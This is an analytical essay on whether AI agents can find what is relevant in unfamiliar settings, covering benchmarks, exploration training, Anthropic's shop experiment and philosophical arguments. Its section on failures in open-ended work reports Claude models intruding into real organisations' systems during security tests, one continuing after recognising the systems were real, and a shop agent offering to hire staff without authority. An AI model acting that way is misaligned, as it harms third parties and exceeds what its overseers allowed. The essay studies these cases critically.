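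ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about which set-up gives the better measure. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a standard set-up without any provider's special settings makes comparisons between models fair. OpenAI argued that its settings match how people actually use its models. The Provider Adapter seems the better guide to whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar environment, because the human testers could remember why they had made their last move, even though they had no notebook. The Standard score is still useful, but it measures more narrowly how well a model can learn a game when it has to choose every fact it keeps.

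The harness accounts for only part of Astra's progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large increase.

Astra's notes show some of the steps. It invented a compact notation for each game, in which one line might give the turn, the player's position and direction, and whether they were carrying anything. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run programs. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes and added rules for combat and moving patrols. For the testing step, it wrote another program to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen.

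With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded, but it found that once a frontier model has worked out a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Reaching the right hypothesis was apparently harder for these models than acting on it.

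By November, several other models had scored at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* combines results from both harnesses, these scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%.

### Completing a task without knowing the place

An agent can reach its goal while learning little about its surroundings. Someone who follows a friend to a station may arrive on time but not know the way back. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Task2Quiz, a test that measures task success and knowledge of the environment separately. Agents first complete tasks in text games, such as fetching an object from a locked room. They then answer questions about where things are, how the rooms connect, which direction one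 room lies from another, which key fits which lock, and whether a door or container is locked or open.

The benchmark has 30 environments, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. Together, the tasks in each environment cover as many of its rooms and objects as possible, so a successful agent has had many chances to learn. The table gives the results for agents that kept the full history of their actions in the context window. Its last column covers only the questions about hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked.

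| Model | Tasks completed | All questions | Hidden properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% | 27.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% | 43.7% |

The model that completed the most tasks scored lowest overall on the quiz, and the model that completed the fewest scored highest. Liu and colleagues conclude that success at a task is a poor measure of understanding. Part of this pattern may come from the scoring. If an agent never visited the kitchen, the benchmark treats a question about the apple there as unanswerable for that agent, so that it doesn't lose marks for something it had no chance to see. An agent that explores little will have more of these questions, and may get credit for answering that it doesn't know. Qwen's top quiz score therefore doesn't show that it understood the environments best.

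The weak results on hidden properties are easier to interpret. An agent can see a box by entering the room, but it has to try the lid to learn whether the box is locked. An agent pursuing only its current task has no reason to try. Liu and colleagues identify this reluctance to explore as a major bottleneck. The reluctance does no harm while the task stays the same, but if the next task requires the box, the agent will have to explore again.

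They also tested the three open models with three memory systems, which store selected information from the agent's past and retrieve it later. Every system lowered every model's task score. GLM-4.6, for example, fell from 61% with the full history to between 39% and 51%. The effect on quiz scores was smaller and sometimes positive. Liu and colleagues suggest that the systems lose details the agent later needs, which would be another failure of recording. A full history avoids this problem only while it fits in the context window.

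### Training agents to explore

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent little reason to explore for the sake of a later attempt. If it clicks on an uncertain square in Minesweeper and hits a mine, it learns something about the board, but the attempt ends without a reward. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, developed a method called LAMER that rewards such discoveries. During training, the agent gets up to three attempts at the same puzzle from the same starting position. After a failure it writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next, and this text stays in its context window for the next attempt. Leaving aside discounting within an attempt, the training credits an action in the first attempt with

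reward in attempt 1 + 0.6 × reward in attempt 2 + 0.36 × reward in attempt 3.

If success is worth 1, a failed first attempt still receives 0.6 when the second succeeds. The agent can therefore benefit from taking a risk early if it uses what it finds. The reward also trains the reflections, because each reflection receives credit from the attempt that follows it.

The results for ordinary reinforcement learning suggest why this might be necessary. An agent trained with one standard method solved 48.8% of Minesweeper boards on its first attempt and 51.6% within three. In WebShop, the figures were 67.6% and 69.1%. The two extra attempts helped little, as we would expect if the agent mostly repeated its first approach. Jiang and colleagues, who trained the small model Qwen3-4B, report that LAMER beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban,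 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on WebShop. They gave both methods the same number of attempts per training update, so extra practice doesn't explain the difference.

LAMER also did better on harder puzzles and on two types of household task in ALFWorld that were left out of training. This is good evidence that the agent learned a way of exploring that is useful beyond its training tasks. But the new household tasks still involve familiar commands and objects, so they are a fairly small step towards a new context. LAMER also depends on the agent being able to start again from the same position after reflecting on an attempt, which it can't do if it has deleted a company's only backup.

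Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, tried to improve exploration within a single attempt. They describe an ALFWorld agent that repeated an invalid action, and received the same failure message, until it ran out of steps. Another kept going back and forth between the fridge and the microwave because its reasoning failed to account for what it had just observed. To discourage such repetition, they subtract a small amount from the reward whenever an observation exactly matches an earlier one in the same attempt. They chose this over a bonus for new observations because a bonus might lead the agent to seek out observations unrelated to its task.

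ALFWorld gives the same message for every invalid action, so after the first one the penalty discourages all of them, including ones the agent hasn't tried. Dupty and colleagues report higher success rates than recent methods in ALFWorld and WebShop, with fewer invalid and repeated actions. Success in household scenes absent from training would mostly be evidence that the agent can handle new instances, since the rooms are new but fridges and microwaves work as before.

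The penalty could do harm in other environments. If an agent tries three boxes and reads "It is locked" each time, the text is the same, but the agent has learned about a different box. In an environment that changes by itself, looking again may be the only way to notice a change. Dupty and colleagues suggest more sophisticated measures of information for environments where the same state can have several descriptions, but an agent would also need to recognise when the same words describe different things.

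More capable models may still get into loops. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports complaints from users that GPT-6.2 Astra repeated steps in long tasks, despite its perfect score on the games. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is.

### New contexts or one broad context

The case for treating each ARC-AGI-3 game as a new context is quite strong. The designers tried to make the games unlike existing video games and unlike one another. They judged two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The private games also share few mechanics with the public ones. A row of marks may count moves in one game and be part of a lock in another, so a player can't simply carry over a list of relevant features.

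But the games also have much in common that an experienced player could rely on. The model learns from the official prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The first level is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, later levels build on earlier ones, and nothing outside the grid matters. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. An agent could succeed through a broad skill at solving unfamiliar puzzle games, without being able to tell when it was no longer in a puzzle. In Wheeler's terms, that would be an impressive solution to the intra-context problem for a very wide context.

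People use the same skill when they play the games, so a model's use of it is no reason to discount its score. The important question is whether the model can also adapt outside games. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. The model therefore could not have memorised this game, but it may have been familiar with its predecessor or with other card games.

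Training for the format would make the skill narrower still. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which consist of static puzzles on coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours those benchmarks use, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. Developers could also have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions. The evidence about Gemini shows that its training included ARC data. It doesn't show that anyone intended to raise its score, or that developers trained later models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

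On the November leaderboard, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same three tests. The models' skill with the static puzzles in the first two tests evidently didn't carry over to the games in the third, which they had to explore. That could be because they had learned the format of the older puzzles, or because exploring and remembering are separate abilities that they lack.

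Harnesses can be specialised too. Researchers designed one using three public games, then tested it on others they had not seen. In a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness's strategy suited some new games but was useless in others, which an average score would have hidden.

Experiments could separate skill with one format from wider adaptation by changing a game's appearance but keeping its logic. *DiG-bench* (2026) did roughly this with text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, in which people lost the efficiency advantage they had over models in the originals. This suggests part of the models' early difficulty came from reading grids rather than discovering rules. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the original puzzles depend on space in a way that text can't reproduce. *DiG-bench*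 also compares play with and without the rules. An agent that wins only when given the rules can carry out a plan but has trouble discovering what to plan for.

Controlling a robot would be a harder test, but the results can be difficult to interpret. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test of nine models controlling a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before facing scenes with new layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of 100 attempts. None of the models got any laundry into the washing machine, and seven broke a dish at least once after being told that it was fragile. The models struggled most with grasping objects, so many of the failures are weak evidence about whether they had identified what mattered. The software around the model also affected performance.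 In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised GPT-6.2 Astra's successes at standing up bottles from five out of ten to ten out of ten.

The most direct test would break an assumption that puzzle games share. Halfway through a game, for example, the screen might show signs that the controls also operate real machinery and that someone is standing next to it. The right response would be to stop playing, although neither the rules nor the score would indicate this. The designers would have to keep such cases out of training, because an agent that had practised on many of them would have learned to check for machinery. Ye's experiment, which changed the agent's tools without telling it, is a step towards such a test, but the agent's goal stayed the same throughout.

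## Failures in open-ended work

In puzzle games, a player can assume that nothing outside the screen matters. An agent at work can't assume this, because nobody has listed in advance what could matter. In 2026, some security tests were badly configured, which accidentally made a similar assumption false.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to find a piece of hidden information on another machine in a fictional scenario. Anthropic told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that helped run the tests. Nobody had told them where they were allowed to look. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to these intrusions.

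According to Anthropic, the models at first thought what they found was part of the exercise. This was a reasonable mistake, since they had false information and such exercises often include realistic details. But Anthropic's account only partly supports the idea that they mistook a live network for an exercise throughout. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real in all four of its runs, and continued each time. In its summary, Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but its detailed account describes such reasoning in only two of the runs.

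Claude Mythos 5 fits the idea better. It noted early that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the date as 2026, and never reconsidered. A third model, which Anthropic uses for internal research, also treated real machines as simulated for most of its run. It stopped when it found that one of them had no connection to the exercise.

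If a model supposes that an exercise can imitate the world perfectly, it can't use anything it sees to work out whether it is in one. Anthropic thinks a human participant who had to go to the same lengths as the model would probably have realised that the network was real. Even for someone 95% sure of being in a simulation, the remaining one-in-twenty chance of harming strangers would have been a good reason to stop.

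False information explains how these runs began, but not why Opus 4.7 continued. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The assigned goal may have been enough to keep the models going, if they gave it more weight than the possible harm. Only the newest model stopped, but the three models were in different situations, so this is weak evidence that newer models judge their context better. The evidence also comes from Anthropic's account of its own products, published while the company was still arranging an independent review.

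### A shop in an office

A year earlier, Anthropic had tried Claude in a more ordinary job. *Project Vend* describes about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude's instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products and to avoid bankruptcy. It could search the web, message customers, set prices and keep notes. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, stocked the shelves and, without telling Claude, also acted as the wholesaler.

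Claude was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, and it refused requests for harmful ones. It had much more trouble with prices. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claude replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out. When employees started ordering metal cubes, it quoted prices without looking up the cost and sold cubes at a loss.

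Claude also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, which lowered the price for nearly everyone because, as one employee pointed out, they made up 99% of its customers. An item that cost the shop $2 and was priced at $2.50 would sell for $1.88 after the discount, a loss of 12 cents. Claude called the employee's observation an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, and the shop lost money.

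A competent shopkeeper would have noticed all of this without help. Anthropic blames inadequate tools, poor memory and Claude's training as a helpful assistant, and each explanation fits different mistakes. With the metal cubes, Claude lacked a fact it needed, though it had a search tool and an obvious reason to use it. The return of the discounts looks more like a failure of memory. The shop's full history was too long for the context window, so Claude could keep to its decision to end the discounts only if it recorded the decision and later checked the record.

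Helpfulness could explain why Claude gave customers discounts and even free goods. Agreeing to a reasonable request is usually right for an assistant, so a request may have become a shortcut cue that misled Claude in a shop, where customers want lower prices than the owner should accept. But helpfulness doesn't explain why Claude failed to order the Irn-Bru, which a shopkeeper eager to please would have done, or why it charged $3 for Coke Zero that customers could get for free. In both cases Claude had the necessary facts in the conversation but didn't act on what they implied for its profits.

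A later instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claude now had a system for tracking customers, a better web browser and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. Its instructions also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. The shop's loss-making weeks became rare.

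Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. They worked partly because the designers had learned from the first phase that Claude needed to consider costs and delivery times. Dennett described designers similarly patching programs by hand after something unexpected went wrong.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which seems to have helped less. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots.

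The agents still struggled with unfamiliar situations. An engineer proposed that the office snack shop sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January. Both agents were enthusiastic until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Most shopkeepers, including many who didn't know about the law, would wonder why a snack shop should bet on onion prices.

When an employee reported shoplifting, Claude tried to hire them as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also had no authority to hire anyone. It dropped the idea when someone explained this, just as the chief executive had cancelled the onion contract. In these cases the agents could use a relevant fact once they had it, but they hadn't looked for it before making an offer.

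It is unclear how much the newer models contributed to the improvement in the shop's finances, because the tools and instructions also changed and employees had grown tired of pressing Claude for discounts. Some employees were trying to trick Claude, which made the job harder than running most office shops. Newer models have since replaced all the versions in the experiment, so its results don't show how well current models would do.

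### Research that the original authors rejected

In open-ended research, it can be hard to tell whether a project is going well until an expert reads the result, whereas a shop's owner gets some feedback from its profits. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written those papers, and had spent months on the same questions, reviewed what the agents wrote.

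One question was whether researchers could split a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect, without knowing the right answers, that a model for tables of data had become less accurate on new data. The detector had to ignore changes in the data that didn't reduce accuracy, so the agent had to solve a small relevance problem for another system.

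Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for experiments. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help beyond a fix for a bug in the harness. In a survey beforehand, 9 of 11 colleagues had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. Yet the original authors gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6 and the paper on detecting errors 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

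The agents failed partly because they abandoned promising ideas too soon. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or altered artificially, and treated failure as decisive. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the desired kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

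A good researcher would have asked whether those early tests could have detected a real effect. If a small test would miss a real effect 70% of the time, the sensible response to one failure is often to run a better test.

Missing information doesn't explain this failure, because the agents received plenty of criticism. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that human reviewers later raised, including that the personas agent had chosen convenient traits. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents mainly struggled to prioritise, because the serious objections came alongside many minor ones and the agents gave them similar weight.

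Memory accounts for some of the other failures. As the work went on, the agents stopped following explicit instructions, and both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit. The bug in the harness also made one agent lose its context 14 times and the other five times, but their papers were similarly poor. Better memory can help a great deal, as it did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it isn't always enough. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which three leading models kept notes on what they learned from a complex board game but played no better after 30 attempts.

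The agents may also have been pursuing the wrong aim. Their instructions required a paper and didn't let them report failing to find an answer, which may have encouraged them to present failure as a finding. But they had time and money to try again. Both had spent less than half of the $3,000 by the end, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the original deadline, shortly after another rejection from the AI reviewer. Several of the study's authors disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. Poor judgement seems to best describe the agents' response to criticism, because they had received the important objections and treated them as minor.

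A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, had a similar outcome. This agent did find data that had changed in the real world, as a human researcher might have done. But it spent most of its time switching between hypotheses, and used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It began testing a candidate solution on a larger scale only after most of the money was gone.

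Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which they openly acknowledge. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited that model's ability to do this sort of research. These are good reasons not to generalise far, but a more sympathetic reviewer would still have found that a large conclusion rested on a few weak experiments.

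### Messier tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, tried to measure how much harder software and research tasks become when they have less structure, which case studies can't establish. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave each task a "messiness" score by counting how many of 16 features it had. These included a changing environment, a limited resource that the agent could waste, no way to check an answer, and opponents who exploit mistakes. Claude's shop had several of these features.

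Among tasks that took people equally long, the agents' success rate was about 8.1 percentage points lower for each additional point on the messiness score, so a five-point difference would mean a success rate about 40 percentage points lower. Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation left after accounting for task length, so agents still found some messy tasks fairly easy and some tidy ones hard.

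Progress was no slower on the messier tasks. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and tidier groups. This is evidence that agents' improvement is not limited to tasks with the complications removed.

But the messier group wasn't very messy. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. They had also chosen features that seemed to trouble the models of the time, which may exaggerate the effect and make the score less useful for later models. Newer research experiments by Kirgis and colleagues involve tasks in that higher range. They suggest that such work was still too hard for strong agents in mid-2026, but two papers without a comparison over time can't show how fast agents are improving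 at it.

Kwa and colleagues also found that agents often failed to look for useful information. In one task, the agents knew that a file on the same machine explained how to use an interface, but they usually guessed the commands and read the file only after an error. This habit does little harm when a wrong guess produces an error message, but some harmful commands run without one. An agent that deletes a company's only backup, for example, may just be told that the deletion succeeded.

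### A large job with existing tests

Agents have done much better on some very large jobs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner's team converted Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Sumner isn't an impartial witness, because he created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, provides some outside evidence. He found the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy of Anthropic's coding tool, and concluded that the Rust version was apparently running on millions of devices.

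In *Bun Runtime Rewritten in Rust*, Sumner announced that the new version passed 99.8% of Bun's existing tests on one kind of Linux system. If a change broke something that a test covered, the test failed. The agent did not have to work out whether that behaviour was important, because whoever wrote the test had already decided that it was. The agents could also answer many questions about what the new program should do by checking the old one. Claude's shop at first had no comparable tests or earlier program to check against, although the later display of purchase costs made one common mistake easier to detect.

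The success can't be credited to the tests alone. Willison describes a very sophisticated process that included trial runs and adversarial review, in which reviewers look for faults in the work. Sumner is also an expert on the program, whereas the research agents worked mostly alone, and he used a different model. Still, the kind of work probably mattered more than the model. In an earlier experiment that Kirgis and colleagues mention, an agent with a similar harness and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, built and released an iPhone app.

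Existing tests also missed some of what mattered most to Sumner, who wanted to move to Rust because he was tired of dealing with memory leaks and crashes. The old version had these faults despite its tests, so a perfect score on the same tests wouldn't prove that the new version was free of them. Rust's compiler rejects many programs that misuse memory, but people had to recognise that these faults justified a rewrite and choose a language that would help prevent them. They also had to judge which of the remaining test failures mattered and decide what to do about them. In a suite of 10,000 tests, a pass rate of 99.8% would leave 20 failures.

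## Whether any algorithm can find what is relevant

Some critics think that an algorithm is the wrong sort of thing to find what is relevant, so better memory, tools or training could never be enough, though they might correct many of the failures in open-ended work. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) defends this view by comparing algorithms with living things. It defines an algorithm broadly, as a sequence of precisely defined logical or mathematical operations that performs some computation. The operations may run in parallel or involve chance, so the definition covers language models and robot software.

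### Small worlds and large worlds

Jaeger relies on the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, every problem is well defined, with a starting state, a goal state and a finite set of possible steps between them. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and an agent has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. For example, someone who senses that a friendship has gone wrong has no list of possible moves and no exact description of the goal.

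The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. An algorithm's world consists of its code, its formatted data and the computer it runs on. People supply all of this, along with the measure of success. However much data it contains, this is a small world.
2. Organisms live in a large world, so an organism must pick out the features that bear on a problem before it can solve it.
3. An algorithm can't do this in general. To search for the relevant features, it needs a defined set of candidates, but defining that set already requires knowing what is relevant.
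4. Organisms can do it because things matter to them. As Barandiaran and Almendros also argue, an organism has goals of its own because it must keep producing its own parts to survive, a process called autopoiesis.
5. An algorithm has nothing at stake and only one way of framing its world. It therefore never meets the relevance problem, and cannot solve it.

Jaeger holds both that the relevance problem doesn't exist for algorithms and that it is notoriously intractable for AI. These claims seem to conflict, because a system can hardly fail at a problem it never faces, but they can both be true if the designer faces the problem instead. The designer decides what the data will contain and what counts as success, and the algorithm goes wrong when the designer leaves out something that matters. Dreyfus similarly criticised robots with fixed responses. Jaeger extends the criticism to systems that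 learn, because he thinks any correlations they find were already in the data, even if no person could have seen them.

### Relevance realization

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) develops the biological side of the argument. Co-author John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist, had proposed in 2012 that people find what is relevant through a process he called relevance realization. He compared relevance to evolutionary fitness, since no feature is relevant in every situation, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment (a thick coat helps in the Arctic and harms in the desert). So a theory can't list what relevant things have in common, but it might explain the process that finds them.

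Vervaeke had in mind opponent processing, in which an agent plays competing strategies against each other and shifts its effort between them. Someone looking for lost keys can search one room thoroughly or glance around several, and switch when the current approach isn't working. An agent can likewise switch between using what it knows and exploring further.

None of this seems impossible for a computer. *Realize What Matters* (2026) translates the theory into computational principles for organising more information than a reasoner can easily handle. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that Vervaeke's original account treats the allocation of effort as an algorithm, but object that it takes the agent's goals for granted. They try to explain where those goals come from.

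Their explanation is a loop between an organism's goals, the actions available to it, and its affordances, the opportunities and obstacles in its surroundings. Suppose sugar and a toxin lie in the same direction from a bacterium. Because the bacterium has to stay alive, the sugar is an opportunity and the toxin is an obstacle. Swimming towards them changes what it will meet, which may change what it does next. Affordances also depend on the organism. A paramecium, a microscopic single-celled organism, has to drill through water as if it were syrup, while a porpoise needs a streamlined body to swim through it.

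Each part of the loop keeps changing the others, and evolution adds new goals and actions that nobody could have listed beforehand. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no model with a fixed set of possibilities could capture the whole process. They describe relevance realization as turning an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. In their view, no algorithm can do this, because an algorithm needs a well-defined problem to begin with.

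### An agent on a live network

Jaeger's argument starts from the claim that an algorithm has access to its whole world, which is hard to accept of an agent on a live computer network. An agent clearing space on a server may have no information about a file it hasn't opened, and the Claude models that broke into three organisations were at first mistaken about whether the machines were real. Jaeger also thought it extremely unlikely that an artificial general intelligence would soon act outside the computing environment people had prepared for it. Those Claude models were not artificial general intelligences, but they did act outside the environment their testers had in mind.

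He replies that the network reaches the model only as text in a fixed format, through an interface that people built. GPT-3, for example, can take in 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about 10⁹⁶²⁸ possible full-length inputs. Although this set is enormous, one could define all of it in advance.

Defining the format of an agent's inputs doesn't define the problems it faces. A telegraph operator also received messages in a fixed format, as dots and dashes. The code was a small world, but a sinking ship that sent a message was in a large one, and the operator could misjudge how serious the situation was. Similarly, the instruction "free up space without deleting anything important" is well-formed text, but nobody has defined "important". Jaeger could answer that the operator knew about ships from a life outside the telegraph office. That is a serious objection, but it is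 about how symbols get their meaning and no longer depends on the size of the algorithm's world.

He could also say that the model's real task is its training task, such as predicting the next token, which is exactly defined. But that task explains how the model got its weights, much as natural selection explains how a bacterium got its receptors. It doesn't determine everything the model will encounter in use.

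The comparison with bacteria also weakens the third step. If every search for relevant features needed an earlier search, bacteria couldn't find what is relevant either. Jaeger says they can, because evolution gave them mechanisms that tell food from poison. Jaeger and colleagues add that these mechanisms came from trial and error over countless generations, and that a bacterium has no intentions or awareness. But a built-in mechanism can also end the regress in a machine, as in the smoke alarm example, and training can build such mechanisms into a network, so the regress doesn't distinguish organisms from algorithms.

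### Whether mattering requires being alive

The argument now depends mostly on its fourth step, which says that things matter only to a system that maintains itself. Jaeger and colleagues write that a system has no reason to act if it can't perish, or at least suffer strain or damage. Ordinary software doesn't seem to meet this condition, because an operator can stop a program, store it for a year and reload it unharmed.

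A robot could have something to lose, in the sense that some events would leave it unable to continue. A delivery robot, for example, can run out of charge or break a wheel on a kerb, and its designers could train it to avoid both. Jaeger and colleagues would say that this isn't enough. A candle flame can go out and a hurricane can blow over, but nothing matters to either of them. They think things can matter only to a system that also manufactures itself, which the robot doesn't do. They regard a motive that comes from outside the system as an imitation of a real one.

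This may be a good account of what it is for something to matter to the robot, but it is much less clear why the origin of a goal should affect an agent's ability to find what serves it. Suppose an accountant sorts a client's receipts for a tax return. Which receipts are relevant depends on the tax rules and the client's affairs, and has almost nothing to do with keeping the accountant alive. Jaeger might reply that the accountant can adopt a client's goal only because she cares about something of her own, such as her pay. That could explain why she does the work, but not how she picks out the right receipts.

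Something can be relevant to a task or to an agent. A client's receipts are relevant to the tax return no matter who sorts them, but they matter to the accountant only if she has some stake in the result. Jaeger's argument is about relevance to an agent, whereas the robots in Dennett's story failed to find the fact relevant to their task in time to use it.

### Computing the organisation of a living thing

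Even if relevance did require the organisation of a living thing, a program might have that organisation. Jaeger partly concedes this. Researchers have long known how to produce self-reproducing patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Jaeger also cites work that uses programs that can rewrite their own rules to model how the parts of a living cell produce one another. He sees no reason in principle why a program couldn't emulate this process, though he points out that current AI systems don't work this way.

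He gives two reasons why an emulation would still fall short. One is that software doesn't build the computer it runs on, whereas the enzymes that read a cell's genetic instructions are also made by following them, so the instructions and machinery can't be separated. This difference is real, but it counts against a program's ability to find what is relevant only if that ability depends on making one's own parts, which is the point in dispute.

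The other reason comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. He observed that whatever produces one part of an organism is itself produced by another part, and concluded that an algorithmic model can never capture such a system completely. Jaeger and colleagues compare this with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any sufficiently rich and consistent formal system leaves some true statements unprovable. Since mathematicians can't completely formalise mathematics, they see no reason to expect that anyone could formalise the world.

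However, an agent doesn't need a complete model of life to act well. A weather forecast leaves out almost everything about the atmosphere but can still correctly predict rain. People also miss relevant things. Rosen's argument shows at most that a model leaves something out. To show that algorithms must do worse than people, it would also have to show that people reliably use what the model leaves out to find what matters.

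Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, give another reason to be cautious about such arguments. Mathematicians have proved that some questions about models of physical systems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. But the known examples all involve some kind of infinity, such as unlimited precision, which may not exist in nature. The proofs therefore don't show that any real process is beyond computation.

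Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands distinguish the claim that a computer can model a system from the claim that the system is itself computing. Their example is the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates a steam engine. An engineer can describe its behaviour with an algorithm, but the device just moves as its physical design dictates. They think scientists should take seriously the possibility that some of the mind isn't algorithmic either. This is compatible with much of what Jaeger and colleagues believe about organisms, but it doesn't support their claim about what machines can do, because a program that modelled a mind well enough could choose the same actions even if the mind was not a program.

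Whether simulating relevance realization would be enough depends on what we want from the model. If relevance realization is like eating, simulating it won't make anything matter to a computer, just as simulating a meal won't feed anyone. If we only want an agent to avoid deleting a backup folder, it is more like arithmetic, where a simulated calculator still gives real answers, because a correct choice saves the backup however the agent arrived at it.

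An online review, also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization*, objects that Jaeger and colleagues consider only classical computation and leave out unconventional ways of processing information. It explores whether a broader idea of computation could solve the relevance problem. If it could, that would weaken their claim that cognition isn't computational at all. The objection does less to defend today's language models, which run on conventional digital computers, the kind of machine Jaeger had in mind.

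### Form and meaning

The philosopher Lisa Miracchi also thinks that current AI takes the wrong approach to the problem, but for a different reason. In *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research* (2020), she argues that intelligent agents respond to what things mean, while a computation responds only to their form. A program that receives the word "fire" reacts to a pattern of characters, and would react the same way if the pattern meant "lunch". Engineers try to make the patterns affect one another as their meanings would require. Miracchi thinks this works only in specialised conditions, and that substituting form for meaning makes AI systems brittle.

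She gives the example of a rule most adults follow, that you don't show up empty-handed when a colleague invites you to dinner. The invitation may come by email, by post or in conversation, in almost any words. The gift might be wine, flowers, or a toy for the colleague's child. No physical feature is common to all the invitations or all the gifts. The same words or actions can also mean something else. A colleague who is a close friend might show you an invitation because they want help drafting it for someone else. A guest might arrive with a bottle of wine they bought on the way and mean to take home.

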